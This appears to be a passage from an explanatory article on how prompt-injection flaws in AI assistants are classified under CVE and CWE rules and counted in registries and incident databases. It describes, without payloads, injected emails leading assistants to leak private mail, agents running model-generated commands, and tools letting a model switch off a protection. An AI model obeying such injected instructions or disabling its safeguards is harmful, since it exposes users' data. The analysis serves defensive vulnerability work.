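Under another rule, getting past a protection that is known to be imperfect shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An email that gets past an injection filter is therefore not enough to show a vulnerability. The same rule could apply to training a model to resist injections, which lowers their success rate but not to zero. On that reading, a model that sometimes follows injected instructions would get no identifier, which is close to what NVIDIA recommends. But the rules mention neither training nor prompt injection, so a CNA could decide otherwise.

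Other rules fit NVIDIA's position less well. CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, and should err on the side of assigning one when they can't reach a clear decision. The CVE Program reasons that people can then at least identify and discuss the issue. An identifier for a model could serve that purpose even if nobody knew how to repair the model.

### A playbook in draft

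The CVE Program's AI working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products before the CVE Board met on 1 October 2025. The draft was meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should get CVE identifiers, and it covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

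That supports the application view, but the minutes give no figures. The group was also advising a programme that identifies flaws in products, and such flaws are easiest to recognise in applications. Board members discussed publishing case studies and asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities apart from weaknesses and exploits. The dispute over injection involves the same confusion.

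*No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's post for the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of the group's early conclusions. Injections that only get past a detector would generally receive no identifier, but those that produce a classic security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, could receive one. A single email can do both, since an attacker may have to get past a filter before stealing anything. The effect would then decide the matter, as it does in most bounty programmes.

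The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI on 30 July. It was about using AI to find vulnerabilities, not about flaws in AI systems, and attacks on prompts came up only in a summary of survey comments. The rules that took effect in August don't mention prompt injection, so CVE Numbering Authorities have to apply general rules to it.

### Two weaknesses for one email

A CVE record should also name the kind of weakness behind the flaw, using the CWE catalogue. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, added two entries in 2024 that could apply to the stranger's email.

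MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. *CWE-1426* covers products that don't properly check the output of a model when they can't directly control that output.

| | CWE-1427 | CWE-1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the product goes wrong | Before the model, in building the prompt | After the model, in checking its output |
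| Use in CVE records | Allowed | Discouraged |
| MITRE's warning | Indirect injection may have a different root cause | Prompt injection works against many different weaknesses |

Neither entry fits the email assistant well. Its builder may have put the stranger's message under the correct tag for tool output, and the model may have obeyed it anyway. In that case she built the prompt as well as anyone can, so CWE-1427 does not describe her mistake. Her mistake was letting the harness send whatever the model proposed, which CWE-1426 does describe. But MITRE discourages CNAs from using CWE-1426 because people often misinterpret it and MITRE expects to revise it.

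CWE-1427 also partly reflects the view that these attacks are model vulnerabilities. MITRE explains that language models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate, and lists poor training as one way to introduce the weakness. It rates cleaning up the user's input as a highly effective remedy. This works in MITRE's example, where the program expects two CWE numbers and can reject anything that isn't a number in the right format. But the text of an email has no such format, and Nasr and colleagues showed that filters for ordinary text hold up poorly against attackers who adapt.

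In its notes on CWE-1426, MITRE says that AI research has concentrated on attacks and their effects and neglected root causes. It adds that many flaws reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection flaws, except that the dangerous input comes from the model's output instead of directly from the attacker. A CNA that agrees will classify such a flaw under an older CWE entry. MITRE did this in its record of the Claude Code website flaw, which it classed as a permissive list of allowed inputs. Someone who searches only for CWE-1427 would miss that record, even though the attack required the model to follow a stranger's instructions.

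### From 11 records to 29

The number of CVE records under CWE-1427 is small and rising. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which ranks weaknesses by number of records, listed 11 on 16 July 2026. Its page on the weakness, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed 19 on 15 October. A page with the same title from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 on 17 November.

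The registries' counts don't really conflict. Both registries take their records from the official CVE list, and CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes at least eight records published after GCVE's count. The other two may also be new, or someone may have later added the weakness to older records.

Still, the new records don't show that attacks nearly tripled in four months. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned four of the eight, so a change in one CNA's habits could noticeably alter the trend. Records can also appear long after a flaw becomes public. GCVE gives 5 March as the public date for a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, but the record dates from 18 August.

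About four of the ten records that CIRCL shows in full fit the definition of CWE-1427. In one of these, the project-management program Vikunja put project titles written by other members into the part of the prompt that holds authoritative instructions. In another, users of a monitoring product could make its assistant reveal its system prompt. Microsoft had ruled a similar finding by Russell out of scope, so whether such behaviour gets recorded as a vulnerability depends on who receives the report.

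In the other six, the description points elsewhere:

- Two agents ran whatever commands the model produced, with no approved list and no request for approval.
- Two of Amazon's Strands tools let the model switch off a protection.
- An editor's local server accepted requests from any website the user visited.
- An installer from Johnson Controls could load a file from the wrong folder.

Language models appear in the installer's record only in the name of the weakness. Somebody may have meant to enter CWE-427, an old entry for programs that search for files in unsafe places, and added an extra digit.

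Every affected product in the ten records is an application or a tool, not a model. The registries therefore place the flaw in the application, but the definition of CWE-1427 nearly guarantees this result because it covers products that build prompts. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has assessed all ten records. It reports a proof of concept for four and no known active exploitation for any.

### A sample of 128,000 records

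*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) gives a larger count that doesn't depend on which weakness a CNA chose. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to categorise about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. One part of the system proposed a category for each record and another criticised the proposal. The categories were flaws unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the software supply chain for AI, and adversarial attacks on AI itself. The system then sorted the adversarial records by a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

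| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records were therefore traditional flaws in software used to build or run AI. This fits the working group's impression that the problem is seldom in the model. But it is only weak evidence about injection, which belongs in the adversarial third, and a record in that third may still describe a flaw in an application.

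Maugeri's total of about 670 adversarial records is also far above the 11 that GCVE listed under CWE-1427 in July 2026. The adversarial category is broader, since it includes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. CWE-1427 has existed only since November 2024, and CNAs don't always use it. Both figures could be right, but neither is a count of all injection flaws.

The number of records with adversarial implications has risen since 2024. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed records and using other sources, such as full advisories. A classifier can't recognise an injection flaw if the only detail in the record is that a program allowed too many websites. At the July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that models were better at detecting vulnerable code than at naming the specific weakness.

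### One model, 200 applications, three thefts

In a hypothetical example, 200 applications use the same hosted model, which sometimes obeys instructions in text from strangers. This does little harm in 160 of them, because they can only show text to their users. The other 40 can send private data to anyone without asking, and attackers have used 3 of those to steal data.

| What gets counted | Total | Who would count this way |
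|---|---|---|
| Models that obey strangers | 1 | Someone who holds the model view |
| Applications with a harmful permission | 40 | Someone who holds the application view |
| Applications that attackers have exploited | 3 | Someone who counts incidents |

All three totals correctly describe the same situation. The CVE rules don't directly choose between 1 and 40, but one of their tests is close to the question of whether the model or the application is vulnerable. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the CNA has to consider whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier, and if there isn't, they all share one. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign separate identifiers.

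Suppose 30 of the 40 applications only summarise mail and have a sending tool they don't need. Their builders could have used the model securely by leaving the tool out, so each application gets its own identifier. The other 10 answer mail, and there may be no fully secure way to do that with a model that sometimes follows instructions from strangers. A CNA that concluded there was no secure way would give those 10 a single identifier, for a total of 31. A CNA that wasn't sure would give each of them its own, for a total of 40.

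The total could also be higher or lower than that. If each of the 40 applications leaked data in three ways that its builder could fix independently, such as through images, outgoing mail and web requests, the rules would normally call for up to 120 identifiers. But CNAs shouldn't assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available. If 15 of the 40 were assistants that companies had built for their own staff, only 25 applications would qualify, and no public record would show that the mail of those companies' employees was just as exposed.

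Under the rules, the model's compliance and the application's permission don't count as two vulnerabilities. When a flaw exists only because two conditions occur together, the CNA should count the flaw as one vulnerability. The rule doesn't specify which condition is to blame.

### Three trends from the same year

Suppose that a year later builders have released another 100 applications on the same model, 20 of them with the harmful permission. The developer has meanwhile made the model much harder to fool, though not immune. Attackers exploit only one application that year.

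| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Models that obey strangers | 1 | 1 |
| Applications with a harmful permission, in total | 40 | 60 |
| Share of applications with a harmful permission | 20% | 20% |
| Applications exploited during the year | 3 | 1 |

A reporter could truthfully write that the number of vulnerable applications rose by half, that nothing changed, or that exploitation fell by two thirds. The share of badly designed applications stayed the same, so builders were no more careless than before. No one could calculate that share from the registries, because they don't record how many applications exist.

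Other factors also affect real CVE totals. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the July forum that CVE is a naming system, and that part of its growth comes from having more organisations that report flaws. Some participants had seen ten times as many vulnerability reports since AI made flaws easier to find. The August version of the rules added guidance on default settings, which matters for agents. CNAs may not apply it to existing records, so a jump after that date could partly reflect the new guidance.

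### The 39 duplicates

The unit of counting also affects how much researchers are paid. Suppose a researcher demonstrates data theft in each of the 40 applications and reports all 40 cases to the model's developer. If the developer treats the model's obedience as the underlying issue, it pays for one report and closes the other 39 as duplicates. If she instead sends each report to the builder of the affected application, all 40 may be new, and each could get its own identifier under the CVE rules.

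Whether the information reaches the builders matters more than the money. A developer that closes 39 reports may have no reason to contact the 39 builders, who are the only people who can remove the permissions. Thacker's advice to name the harmful action in a report helps, because "this assistant emails private files to strangers" clearly concerns the assistant's builder.

Treating these attacks as application vulnerabilities can duplicate work. Forty builders may each investigate the same behaviour, and none of their 40 records has to mention that the applications share a model. If a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) gave the model's flaw an identifier, all 40 builders could refer to it. Vendors are already supposed to do this when they ship a vulnerable software library. If the vendor and the library's supplier are both CNAs, the rules require the vendor to give the supplier the first chance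 to assign the identifier. If CNAs treated a rented model like a library, builders would have to report its flaws to a developer that may not consider them flaws.

### When the model changes and the version doesn't

Most organisations use CVE records to find out whether their software needs an update. A scanning tool compares the version number of an installed program with the affected versions in the record. This works only if the program behaves the same way until its version changes.

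Suppose version 2.3 of an email assistant leaks mail, and a CNA publishes a record listing that version as vulnerable. In March the model's developer improves the hosted model, and the attack almost stops working, but scanners still report version 2.3 as vulnerable. In June another update makes the model better at writing but easier to fool again. Version 2.4, which passed its builder's tests in April, now leaks mail too, although neither the builder nor her customers have changed anything. Scanners won't flag version 2.4 because the record doesn't list it.

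MITRE advises builders to run each test several times, since a model's answers vary, and to test again whenever the model's weights change. A builder who rents a model can follow the second recommendation only if the model's developer announces every change.

The CVE rules partly account for hosted services. A record can use dates where version numbers don't help, and it must be tagged if every product it lists exists only as a hosted service, so that customers know they may have no fix to install. The tag doesn't apply to an ordinary app that calls a hosted model, because people install the app themselves.

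A registry record of a fix in the harness usually stays accurate when the model changes. For example, if version 2.4 of an assistant refuses to send mail to new recipients without approval, that rule holds whichever model the assistant uses. Registries therefore have a practical reason to treat these attacks as application vulnerabilities, whatever their cause. It also means they will record repairs to applications much more reliably than improvements to models.

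### An incident without a victim

Incident databases should come closest to counting the 3 exploited applications in the example. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that labels events involving AI as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, is about a flaw found by the security firm Varonis, in which a specially made link could use injection to extract a user's data. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

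The monitor labelled this an incident rather than a hazard. Its AI-written explanation is that the researchers had demonstrated the flaw, indicating "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". The entry lists consumers and businesses as affected but describes no theft from any of them. One would expect a pathway to harm to count as a hazard. In the ordinary security sense, Varonis had found a vulnerability and demonstrated an exploit, but no incident had occurred.

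The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view, and one entry can't show how often the monitor makes this mistake. But the mistake could greatly inflate a count. If researchers demonstrated the attack on all 40 applications in the example and the press covered each demonstration, a monitor that worked this way would list 40 incidents, more than ten times the number of real thefts.

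It could also miss some of the 3. The monitor attaches news articles to its entries, so a theft through a little-known assistant may never appear if no journalist reports it. Even with a complete list, a registry would have to decide what counts as one incident. An attacker who reads 500 mailboxes through one application has caused one incident by some definitions and 500 by others.

Manufacturers' reports of active exploitation under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could eventually give a better total. They will include only attacks that somebody notices, so they will probably include few attacks on agents that read security logs.
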